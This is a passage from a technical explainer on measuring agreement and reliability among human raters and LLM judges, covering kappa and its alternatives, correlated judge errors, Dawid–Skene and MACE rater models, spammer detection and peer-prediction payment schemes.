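Some researchers therefore report other measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. PABAK and AC1 stay high when one label dominates.

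These alternatives are poor at catching lazy graders. Suppose two graders read nothing and each pass 95% of answers at random. They agree on 90.5% of the answers. Their PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one, is 0.81, and their AC1 is 0.90, but their kappa is 0. A developer looking for lazy graders should keep using kappa and add more items that deserve the rare label, so that a careful grader has more chances to differ from a careless one.

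*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. Each pair of answers in RewardBench has one labeled as better, and the standard loading software always puts it first. The correct label is therefore "A" for every pair, so every judge has a kappa of 0. When the researchers randomised the order, kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

### What raw agreement overstates

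The same study collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, made by nine providers, on three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, GPT-4o chose the right answer 67% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, and GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88.

On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, the judges matched the human label 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38–0.51. Every judge's kappa was 34–41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and correcting a raw agreement of 85% for it would give a kappa of 0.78, whereas the paper's figure is about 0.48.

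The treatment of ties probably explains much of the remaining gap between raw agreement and kappa. Raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so a judge that picked a winner in those cases would lower only its kappa. The raw figures therefore overstated the judges' agreement with people by counting chance matches and leaving out ties, which are difficult cases.

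A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

The study also found judges whose consistency came partly from position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge when repeating MT-Bench comparisons, with an alpha of 0.992. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one of the two positions 69% of the time. Two copies of this judge would agree almost perfectly, partly because both would favour the same position.

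### Do AI judges agree with people better than people do?

In some studies, a judge agrees with the human label more closely than people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can come from an unfair comparison. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people with one another individually. The median is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to match.

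In one of their datasets, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of Java code were. The alpha between the AI judge, Mistral Large, and the students' median was 0.28, while the alpha among the students was 0.23, so the judge appeared to agree better than the students did. But when the researchers held out each student in turn and compared that student with the median of the other eight, the alpha was 0.40. By that comparison the judge did worse than the students, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

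Agreement with a fairer target can still mislead. On code summaries that all three human raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41–0.45 with the median, while agreement among the raters was about zero. But the researchers had selected these summaries because the raters disagreed, which guaranteed low human agreement. As a control, they put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater led the other raters by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so its original lead isn't evidence that it judges disputed cases better than people do.

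Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the fairer human baseline on all three datasets. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

He and colleagues also propose a single score for a judge. A 0 is the level of a random scorer, similar to the coin-tosser, that ignores the item and picks each score as often as people do. Agreement at the human level gets 1, and items on which people agree closely count for more. Suppose three people all give an answer 5 and a random scorer is, on average, two points away. A judge that gives it a 4 is one point away, half the random scorer's average distance, so it scores 0.5 on this item.

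All three newer models had agreement scores below 0 with human graders on the conciseness of Java summaries, but this doesn't prove that they ignored the summaries. The measure counts the distance between scores, so an attentive judge that is much harsher than people can do worse than a random scorer.

### Graders that share their mistakes

Suppose two judges both pass the 700 longest answers in a batch, and length has nothing to do with quality. They agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1, yet each is no more accurate than a grader who passes 700 answers at random. If an honest grader joins them, its kappa with each of them is about 0. A developer who removed the grader that disagreed most would lose the only one judging quality, and a scheme that paid graders for agreeing beyond chance would pay the two who judged by length.

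Researchers with an answer key can measure this problem. They record whether each judge was right or wrong on each item, then calculate the average correlation ρ̄ between the judges' errors. A panel of *n* judges then carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join, this number can't exceed 1/ρ̄.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring this correlation makes evidence look stronger than it is. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two sets of answers 79% of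 the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Stronger judges shared more errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 for strong models from different companies and 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini.

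Errors by strong models were only weakly correlated with errors by weak models (0.07), so adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a large effective number doesn't guarantee an accurate panel, because weak judges also make more errors. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies.

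*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even greater loss. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

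An answer counts as wrong here if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli chose a third of the items from those that divided people most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was right on only 72% of items, compared with about 94% expected if its judges were independent. How much people disagreed about each item explained only 7–14% of that shortfall.

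### Three levels of agreement

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers always report three levels of agreement together: between judges, between people, and between judges and people. The study covers 42 judges, including fine-tuned versions of the same models, and two sets of AI answers in Indian languages. For one set, three people had each scored the same 1,182 answers, so all three levels could be calculated. Five of the judges scored this set, and the table gives the average correlations.

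| What the graders scored | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Last figure as a share of person with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |

Task quality concerned requirements that a grader could verify. The study classes the other two criteria as subjective, and on those the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. A reader who saw only the first two columns of figures might conclude that the judges could replace the people.

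The judges and the people don't seem to be measuring the same thing. If they were, and all their errors were unrelated, the judge–person correlation would be about the geometric mean of the judge–judge and person–person correlations, which is 0.50 for task quality and 0.36 for each of the subjective criteria. The actual judge–person correlations are lower, especially for the subjective criteria, so the judges must share something that people don't.

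Examples from the health advice answers suggest that the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people also cared about whether the advice was affordable and reassuring. When the graders chose the better of two health answers, kappa was 0.45 between judges and 0.13 between judges and people.

People's scores aren't ground truth, though, and the judges may have caught some made-up facts that the people missed. The gap also varied greatly by language. On average, judges' correlations with one another exceeded their correlations with people by 0.23 in Bengali and by almost nothing in Telugu. The contrast between verifiable and subjective criteria is based on only one verifiable criterion.

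### The angle is a correlation

Mukherjee and colleagues present many of their results as angles. To get an angle, subtract each grader's average from that grader's scores and treat the resulting list of *n* numbers as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation *r* between the two graders, so, ignoring its sign,

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

A correlation of 1 corresponds to an angle of 0°, 0.5 to 60°, and 0 to 90°. For a single criterion, the angle adds no information beyond the correlation.

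To compare judges fairly with people, the researchers averaged two people's scores and measured the judges and a third person against that average. For linguistic acceptability, the typical judge was 75° from this average and the third person was 64° from it, which correspond to correlations of about 0.25 and 0.43.

Averaging the scores of all five judges reduced the angle to 68°. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach 66.5°, still worse than one person. Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share. For task quality, however, the average of two judges came closer to the reference than the third person did.

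### Spread and alignment are separate

The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of a judge's scores divided by that of a person's scores for the same items. A ratio below 1 means the judge's scores vary less than the person's. The average ratio was between 0.69 and 0.78 on the three criteria in the table, and was lowest for task quality, where the judges agreed most with people.

A grader's scores can correlate strongly with people's scores and still be much more spread out, because doubling every score's distance from the average doubles the spread without changing the correlation. A lazy grader that draws scores at random from the human distribution has about the same spread as people, but its correlation with them is about 0.

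When the researchers fine-tuned three open models on human scores for the health answers, the result was close to this second case. The average spread ratio rose from 0.32 to 1.07, while the angle to the human scores fell only from 87.7° to 87.1°. Training made the judges' histograms look much more like human ones but did not bring their scores much closer to people's.

The angle makes the training look slightly less useful than it was. It combines four criteria by taking the largest angle between the judge's set of scores and the human set, so it can stay near 90° even if some criteria improve. The average correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.13, which is still very low. Even this gain may be exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best version of each model at each stage. The average also hides a drop in the correlation for completeness, from 0.13 to 0.08. For accuracy, the judges' scores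 ended up more than twice as spread out as people's.

### The case for consensus

If judges have different biases, pulling them towards one another should help. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea and tests it with ten models that answered the same prompts and then compared pairs of one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts give every model an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rises when the model wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Elo normally uses the same step size for every comparison.

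The new method uses a small neural network to set the step size for each comparison and to soften the judge's win-or-lose verdict. The network receives a numerical representation of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount a verdict when the judge seems to prefer an answer because it resembles the judge's own. Its training target is the average of all the judges' original ratings, so it needs no human labels.

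The researchers tested the trained network on 100 new prompts for which they had human preferences. The standard deviation between judges' ratings fell 63%, from 194 to 71 points. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. These correlations compare ratings of only ten models, so they are rather uncertain.

The plain average of the judges' original ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. This supports the premise that averaging cancels biases, but it also means that a developer who already has ratings from all ten judges may not need the neural network. The correction is more useful for improving an individual judge's ratings.

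The premise was plausible here because each judge was also one of the models being rated. On another set of prompts, some models rated their own answers as much as 90% above the other judges' ratings, while others rated theirs up to 38% below. Averaging can cancel biases towards different models, but not a preference for long answers that most judges share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method might reinforce that preference.

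The arithmetic is the same as for a panel's effective size. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors have correlation ρ, the average of *k* judges has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.21, ten judges reduce the error variance to 29% of a single judge's, and adding more can't reduce it below 21%.

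Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the network that did not receive the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed even more closely, and the standard deviation between their ratings fell to 66 points. But their average correlation with the human ratings dropped to 0.51, below the 0.65 before any correction. A developer who had no human ratings and chose between the two versions by agreement would have picked the one that made the judges worse.

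## Rater-quality models from crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing projects pay many people small sums to label pictures, comments or answers, and some of those people click without looking. Researchers therefore developed statistical models that estimate how good each rater is from the joint distribution alone, without gold items. Kappa gives one number for a pair of graders, whereas these models estimate *a* and *b* for each grader, along with the probability that each answer is good.

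### The Dawid–Skene loop

The best-known model comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a hospital's most senior doctor's answers as the truth biases the estimated error rates of everyone else, because a junior doctor who is right when the senior doctor is wrong gets counted as wrong.

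The model describes each grader by a *confusion matrix*, which lists the probability that the grader assigns each label, given the true label. For pass/fail scores, the matrix contains only *a*, *b*, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*.

Estimating the matrix looks circular. A developer who knew the correct labels could count each grader's mistakes, and a developer who knew how often each grader makes mistakes could work out the most likely labels, but the developer knows neither. The method starts with a rough guess and improves it in a loop:

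1. For each answer, take the share of graders who passed it as the probability μ that it is good.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate *p* and each grader's confusion matrix. An answer with μ = 0.75 counts as three quarters of a good answer and one quarter of a bad one.
3. Use the new error rates to recalculate μ for each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Let *G* be the probability of the verdicts that the answer received if it is good, and *B* their probability if it is bad. Then

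$$\mu = \frac{p\,G}{p\,G + (1-p)\,B}$$

To get *G* and *B*, the method multiplies the graders' individual probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent.

Suppose three honest graders and the coin-tosser score 1,000 answers, of which 750 are good. The table shows how the estimates of Youden's *J* change, assuming each count equals its expected value.

| Round | Estimated *J*, each honest grader | Estimated *J*, coin-tosser |
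|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| After many rounds | 0.80 | 0 |

The coin-tosser looks slightly informative in the first round only because its verdicts helped to form the initial guess. As its estimated *J* falls, the model gives its verdicts less weight, and the estimates for the other graders improve. If two honest graders pass an answer while the third honest grader and the coin-tosser fail it, a majority vote is tied, but the finished model gives the answer a 96% chance of being good.

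Graders in real projects rarely score every item. According to the user's guide for Stan, a statistical modelling program, the model is fairly easy to extend to tables with missing scores.

### Why three graders are enough

The *covariance* between graders explains why the scores contain enough information for the loop to find the estimates. For pass/fail scores, covariance is the rate at which both graders pass an answer minus the product of their pass rates. Two honest graders each pass 70% of answers and agree on passing 61%, so their covariance is 0.61 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.12.

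Under conditional independence, the quality of the answers is the only thing that links two graders' verdicts. A grader's chance of passing an answer is higher by *J* if the answer is good. If we write quality as 1 for good and 0 for bad, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and so

$$\text{cov}_{12} = p(1-p)\,J_1 J_2$$

This gives 0.1875 × 0.64 = 0.12 for two honest graders, which matches the counts, and 0 for an honest grader and the coin-tosser.

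Each extra grader adds two unknowns, *a* and *b*, but doubles the number of possible verdict combinations. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so one frequency is always redundant.

| Graders | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

With three graders, the developer can solve for everything. For three honest graders, the calculation goes as follows.

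1. Multiply grader 1's covariances with the other two and divide by the covariance of those two. The result is *p*(1 − *p*)*J*₁², here 0.12 × 0.12/0.12 = 0.12.
2. For each answer, subtract each grader's pass rate from its score (1 or 0) and multiply the three differences. The average product is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃, here −0.048.
3. Divide this by the square root of the product of the three covariances. The *J*s cancel, leaving (1 − 2*p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = −1.15, so *p* is 0.75.
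4. From step 1, *J*₁² is 0.12/0.1875 = 0.64, so *J*₁ is 0.8. The pass rate of 70% then gives *a* = *b* = 0.9.

All three graders must be informative. If the third is the coin-tosser, its covariances with the other two are 0. These zeros identify it, but step 1 then gives 0/0 for each honest grader, so their error rates remain unknown. A panel that may include lazy graders therefore needs at least three graders who are not lazy.

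*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) makes the same independence assumption, and *StackingNet* uses the covariances to weight AI models. With many graders, a standard matrix calculation on all the covariances gives every grader's *J*, up to a common factor and a choice of sign.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The choice of sign matters because swapping "good" and "bad" fits the scores equally well, however many graders there are. The usual solution assumes that most graders are better than chance, and starting the loop from the majority's verdicts builds this in. If most graders were saboteurs, the method would label the good answers bad and estimate a negative *J* for the honest minority.

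The model also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every answer of a given quality. Suppose three graders know the right verdict on half of the answers, and on the other half each guesses independently, passing 75%. If 75% of the answers in each half are good, each grader fails 62.5% of the bad answers and has a *J* of 0.50. But solving the equations gives about 90% and a *J* of 0.79, because the graders agree so often on the easy answers that they look reliable on the rest too. Some extensions of the model address this by estimating the difficulty of each item.

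Correlated errors can do more damage. In the earlier example, two judges pass the 700 longest answers, though length has nothing to do with quality. If an honest grader joins them, the scores fit the Dawid–Skene model perfectly, but the model's estimate of the truth is the two judges' shared verdicts. Both judges therefore get a *J* of 1, and the honest grader gets a *J* of 0.

With four or more graders, the developer can check for some dependence between their errors, because the model then predicts that cov₁₂ × cov₃₄ equals cov₁₃ × cov₂₄. If two graders share a shortcut, their covariance will usually be too large for this equality to hold. But if all the graders rely on length to the same degree, the equality still holds.

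*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that knowing each judge's true error rates isn't enough to combine their votes correctly when those votes are dependent. In its example, two labels are equally common, and judges 1 and 3 agree about 93% of the time. On one item, judge 1 votes for label 0, while judges 2 and 3 vote for label 1. Multiplying the correct individual probabilities, which treats the votes as independent given the true label, gives a 97% chance that label 1 is right. The actual chance is 4%, because this combination of votes almost never occurs when label 1 is right. The example is extreme, since judges 1 and 3 usually vote for the wrong label.

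They also prove that adding judges may not help. Suppose 75% of answers are good, and nearly all the judges pass four-fifths of the good answers and fail the other fifth. On bad answers, the judges vote independently, and each has a 60% chance of failing the answer. Each judge is better than chance, yet any method that assumes independence will treat near-unanimous failure as overwhelming evidence of a bad answer, and so will be wrong on 15% of all answers, however many judges there are. A better rule would treat near-unanimity in either direction as a sign of a good answer, but the developer could use it only after learning how the judges' votes depend on one another.

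### Spammers and saboteurs

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a *spammer* as a rater whose label is independent of the true label. For pass/fail scores, a spammer is as likely to pass a bad answer as a good one, so *a* = 1 − *b* and *J* is 0. On scales with more than two labels, all the rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are the same. For example, a spammer might give three labels 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, whatever the true label is.

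Their score for ranking raters is

$$S = (a + b - 1)^2 = J^2$$

The score is 1 for a perfect rater, 0.64 for the honest grader and 0 for the coin-tosser. Because of the squaring, a grader who consistently reverses its verdicts, with *a* = *b* = 0.1, also scores 0.64. That grader is as informative as the honest one, because a developer who knows about the reversal can undo it. The table shows how a pass from each grader changes the probability that an answer is good, starting from 75%.

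| Grader | *J* | Score *S* | Chance that an answer is good after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reversed | −0.8 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 75% |

The contractor who deliberately picked the worst answers could therefore still have been useful, provided they did so consistently and most other raters were honest. No later correction could have made the random choices useful.

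Accuracy would be a poor substitute for this score. A grader that passes everything grades 75% of these answers correctly, while the reversed grader grades only 10% correctly. Yet only the reversed grader provides any information. Accuracy also depends on the share of good answers in the batch.

The definition includes bots and raters who don't understand the labelling criteria, but it excludes a lazy grader whose shortcut correlates with quality, because that grader's *J* is above 0.

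Raykar and Yu remove spammers without gold items by fitting a version of the Dawid–Skene model that pulls each rater's *J* towards 0 unless there is evidence in the data that it differs from 0. The method then drops the raters whose *J* stays near 0, re-estimates the labels from the rest, and repeats. On simulated and real data, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer raters.

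### Raters who guess some of the time

On a five-point scale, a full confusion matrix has 20 probabilities to estimate for each rater, which is a lot if the rater has scored only 50 answers. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick et al., 2013) uses a simpler model. In this model, a rater tries on each item with probability θ and, when trying, always gives the correct label. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and follows a personal guessing habit, such as always choosing the first option or passing a random 70% of answers. For the same five-point scale, this takes only five numbers per rater, one for θ and four for the habit.

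With two labels, θ equals *J*. The honest grader has a θ of 0.8, so it behaves as if it knew the correct verdict on 80% of answers and tossed a fair coin for the rest, which gives *a* = *b* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The coin-tosser has a θ of 0 and passes 70% of answers at random. Since θ can't be negative, MACE can't represent a rater who consistently reverses the labels.

MACE assumes that raters who try get every item right. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of anyone, but they accept the simplification because a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in unlabelled data as if they were patterns. They tested MACE on three language tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and used experts' labels to measure how often each rater was right. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with that accuracy.

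| Measure of a rater | Does one sentence follow from another? | Which event came first? | Which meaning does a word have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| θ from MACE | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the third task, nearly everybody chose the same correct meaning, which explains the low figure for kappa. The MACE figures come from a version that assumes in advance that most raters try either almost always or almost never. Without this assumption, MACE's correlation on the third task fell to 0.44.

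Better estimates of the raters improved the labels only a little. MACE got 93% of the labels right on the first task and 94% on the second, compared with 90% and 93% for a majority vote. MACE's advantage was larger in simulations with few good raters. Both methods were more accurate with simulated spammers who answered at random than with ones who always chose the first option, because those who always chose the first option all made the same mistakes.

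Hovy and colleagues also warn against removing the raters who agree least with the others. Removing them always raises the average agreement, so there is no natural stopping point before only one rater is left.

### Checks on runs, speed and attention

Survey researchers have simpler checks for careless answers, such as looking for long runs of the same answer, called straightlining. If a grader passes 70% of answers and the answers come in random order, the chance of finding 30 passes in a row anywhere among 1,000 answers is less than 1%, so a developer who sees such a run has reason to look more closely. The check requires the order in which the grader worked, which an ordinary score table leaves out. It also won't catch a grader who tosses a coin, because their runs are the same length as an honest grader's.

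Other checks use the time spent on each item or attention questions whose answers are obvious to anyone who reads them. An honest rater can occasionally fail one of these too, so a developer shouldn't treat a single failure as proof.

### What real spammers look like

Most tests of these methods use simulated spammers, because researchers usually delete the real ones before publishing their data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that suited the study and still included known spammers.

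| Dataset | What people rated | Scale | Raters | Known spammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of 350 chatbot conversations | 3 points | 123 | 19 |
| Mechanical Turk survey | 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork | 7 points | 207 | 40 |

Every rater answered every item. The researchers ranked the raters by MACE's θ, by average kappa with the other raters, by CrowdTruth, and, for comparison, at random. CrowdTruth measures agreement with others but gives less weight to ambiguous items. The researchers removed raters from the bottom of each ranking and checked how many of them were known spammers.

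On the survey, no method classified the raters more accurately than removing nobody. Each removal makes the classification more accurate if the rater is a spammer and less accurate if the rater is honest. So, however many raters a method removed, at least half of them were honest. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, with the best results at 2–4%. CrowdTruth, like random removal, quickly fell below that baseline.

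When the researchers compared raters by the entropy of their answers, most spammers fell well within the range of the honest raters, which made them hard to find. The spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES, had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer to everything. Raykar and Yu's definition of a spammer includes such raters, but a developer who held the common view that spammers click at random would look for high entropy instead.

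Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the difference by adding simulated spammers. All three methods were good at finding spammers who answered at random. When spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, MACE identified them perfectly on DICES, while kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE also failed on the survey, because most questions had the same most common answer. The spammers' answer therefore matched MACE's estimate of the truth, so MACE rated them as highly competent.

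The poor result for kappa is a little surprising, because a rater who gives every item the same score has a kappa of 0 with any rater whose scores vary. Between two raters who give every item the same score, kappa is 0/0, and the software's handling of these undefined values may have affected the ranking.

Removing more raters also distorted the data. Once the methods had removed more than about 5% of raters, the items' average ratings moved further from the averages among honest raters, because the methods were increasingly discarding honest people with unusual views. The variety of answers to each item also shrank, most of all under CrowdTruth.

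A 5% limit allows a developer to remove only 6 of the 123 DICES raters and 10 of the 207 survey respondents. Even if everyone removed were a spammer, that would eliminate only about a third of the spammers in DICES and a quarter of those in the survey.

The evidence comes from just two datasets, both of opinions, so the limit may not apply to factual tasks. The labels for the known spammers could also be wrong. The data collectors identified spammers using manual checks, attention questions, information such as timing, and the pattern of the answers. Some of the detectable spammers may therefore have been labelled as spammers because their answers had low entropy.

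### The problem for safety ratings

Raters often differ for good reasons on whether a chatbot's answer is safe, since people disagree about what is offensive or harmful. The models described so far assume one correct label per item, so they treat a minority view as error.

Suppose everyone considers 60 of 100 answers safe and 10 harmful, and only a minority considers the other 30 harmful. If the model treats the majority's view as the truth, a careful minority rater has an *a* of 60/90 = 0.67 and a *b* of 1, so *J* is 0.67. A lazy rater who marks everything as safe has a *J* of 0. The score *S* therefore ranks the minority rater above the lazy one, though well below the majority. Filtering by raw agreement would instead discard the minority rater first, because the minority rater matches a majority rater on only 70 answers, while the lazy rater does so on 90.

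If such filtering removed most of the minority, the remaining ratings would make it look as though everybody considered the 30 disputed answers safe. A system trained on those ratings would learn to give similar answers. The error would be hard to notice because the remaining raters would agree with one another more than the full group did.

A developer can separate dissenters from lazy raters by comparing the low-scoring raters with each other. People who share a minority view should agree more than chance predicts, while raters who answer at random or never vary should not. This method can't distinguish a rater whose view is unique from a lazy one. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence from outside the ratings, such as the time spent on the task or test questions with unambiguous answers. These questions can be about facts in the conversation, so that a rater's opinion about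 harm doesn't affect the result.

### Panels of AI judges

Several recent studies apply these models to AI judges, whose mistakes overlap more than the models account for. In these studies, the models did not consistently outperform a simple majority vote.

Kohli ran the Dawid–Skene method on the panel of nine judges that was equivalent to about two independent ones. On the main dataset, the method was right on 70.7% of items, and a majority vote on 72.0%. On three other datasets, the differences ranged from −0.1 to +0.8 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, which requires an answer key, reached only 72.2% on the main dataset. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

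In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested larger panels of 11 to 20 small open models. They also developed two methods, CARE-SVD and CARE-Tensor, which account for biases that judges share. The table gives the percentage of items on which each method matched the human label.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
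| Preferred chatbot answer | 51.7 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Better answer (PKU) | 70.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer answer (PKU) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Preferred reply (SHP) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Better summary | 60.0 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The Dawid–Skene method beat the majority vote on three tasks and lost on the other three. On the two PKU tasks it lost by 15 points, which left it only slightly better than guessing. A developer without human labels couldn't directly tell whether the method had done better or worse than the majority vote. MACE beat the majority vote on all but one task.

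CARE-Tensor extends the three-grader argument. In its model, each answer has a hidden quality and a second hidden property, such as length, that also influences the judges. It sorts the judges into three groups whose errors seem unrelated once both properties are fixed, then solves for the hidden properties from how the three groups' scores vary together. It beat majority vote on all six tasks, while CARE-SVD, which uses only the relationships between pairs of judges, did worse than majority vote on three.

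Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote the same way. In the fullest version of their model, this term can depend on which of the two labels is true. They used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Fullest dependence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
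| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Modelling the dependence produced most of the improvement, and weighting the judges added only 1–3 points. The dependence model needs more scores because it has more to estimate. The results in the table used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task, none of which needed a human label.

Despite these gains, a model of dependence may still miss some shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three language models 84 items that one model had confidently graded wrongly. These judges repeated the wrong grade in 218 of the 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation they consider is that the text of the rubric pointed clearly to that grade, while the human raters had followed some unwritten convention. If so, even judges with very different training would make the same mistake, because they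 all read the same rubric.

When every judge shares a bias, you can't tell from the scores alone which hidden property is quality and which is the bias. CARE-SVD normally treats the property that explains most of the variation shared by the judges as quality, so it picks length if length affects their scores more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify quality when that assumption is in doubt.

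## Peer prediction and tests of shared information

Rater-quality models estimate each grader's quality after the grading is done. *Peer prediction* is meant to change how graders behave, by paying each one according to how its scores relate to other graders' scores for the same items. Under a well-designed rule, careful and honest grading is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that it is each grader's best strategy as long as the others also grade that way. For an AI grader, the payment can be a training reward. A developer can also use the payment formulas to rank graders without paying them.

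### Payment for an implied prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction for ratings of products and sellers. Each rater reports only a score. The system uses this score to predict another rater's report and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is. It calculates the payment with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they state their true probabilities.

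The two honest graders are each right on 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, in a batch that is 75% good. When one passes an answer, the other passes it 87% of the time. When one fails an answer, the other passes it 30% of the time. One proper scoring rule pays a grader 1 − (*y* − *q*)², where *q* is 0.87 if the grader reports a pass and 0.30 if the grader reports a fail, and *y* is 1 if the other grader passes the answer and 0 if not. The table gives the average payment when the other grader is honest.

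| What the grader believes | Reports a pass | Reports a fail |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is good | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| The answer is bad | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Honest reporting earns a higher reward in both rows, averaging 0.86. But if both graders pass everything without reading, each earns 0.98, and neither gains by starting to read. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two graders, one pass/fail item and no information except the graders' reports, there is always an equilibrium in which the graders ignore the item and earn more than they would by reporting honestly.

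The developer also had to know the 87% and the 30% in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. The system can have graders predict one another's reports, an idea Prelec introduced in 2004, or have each grader score several similar items.

### Agreement on a shared item minus agreement on unrelated items

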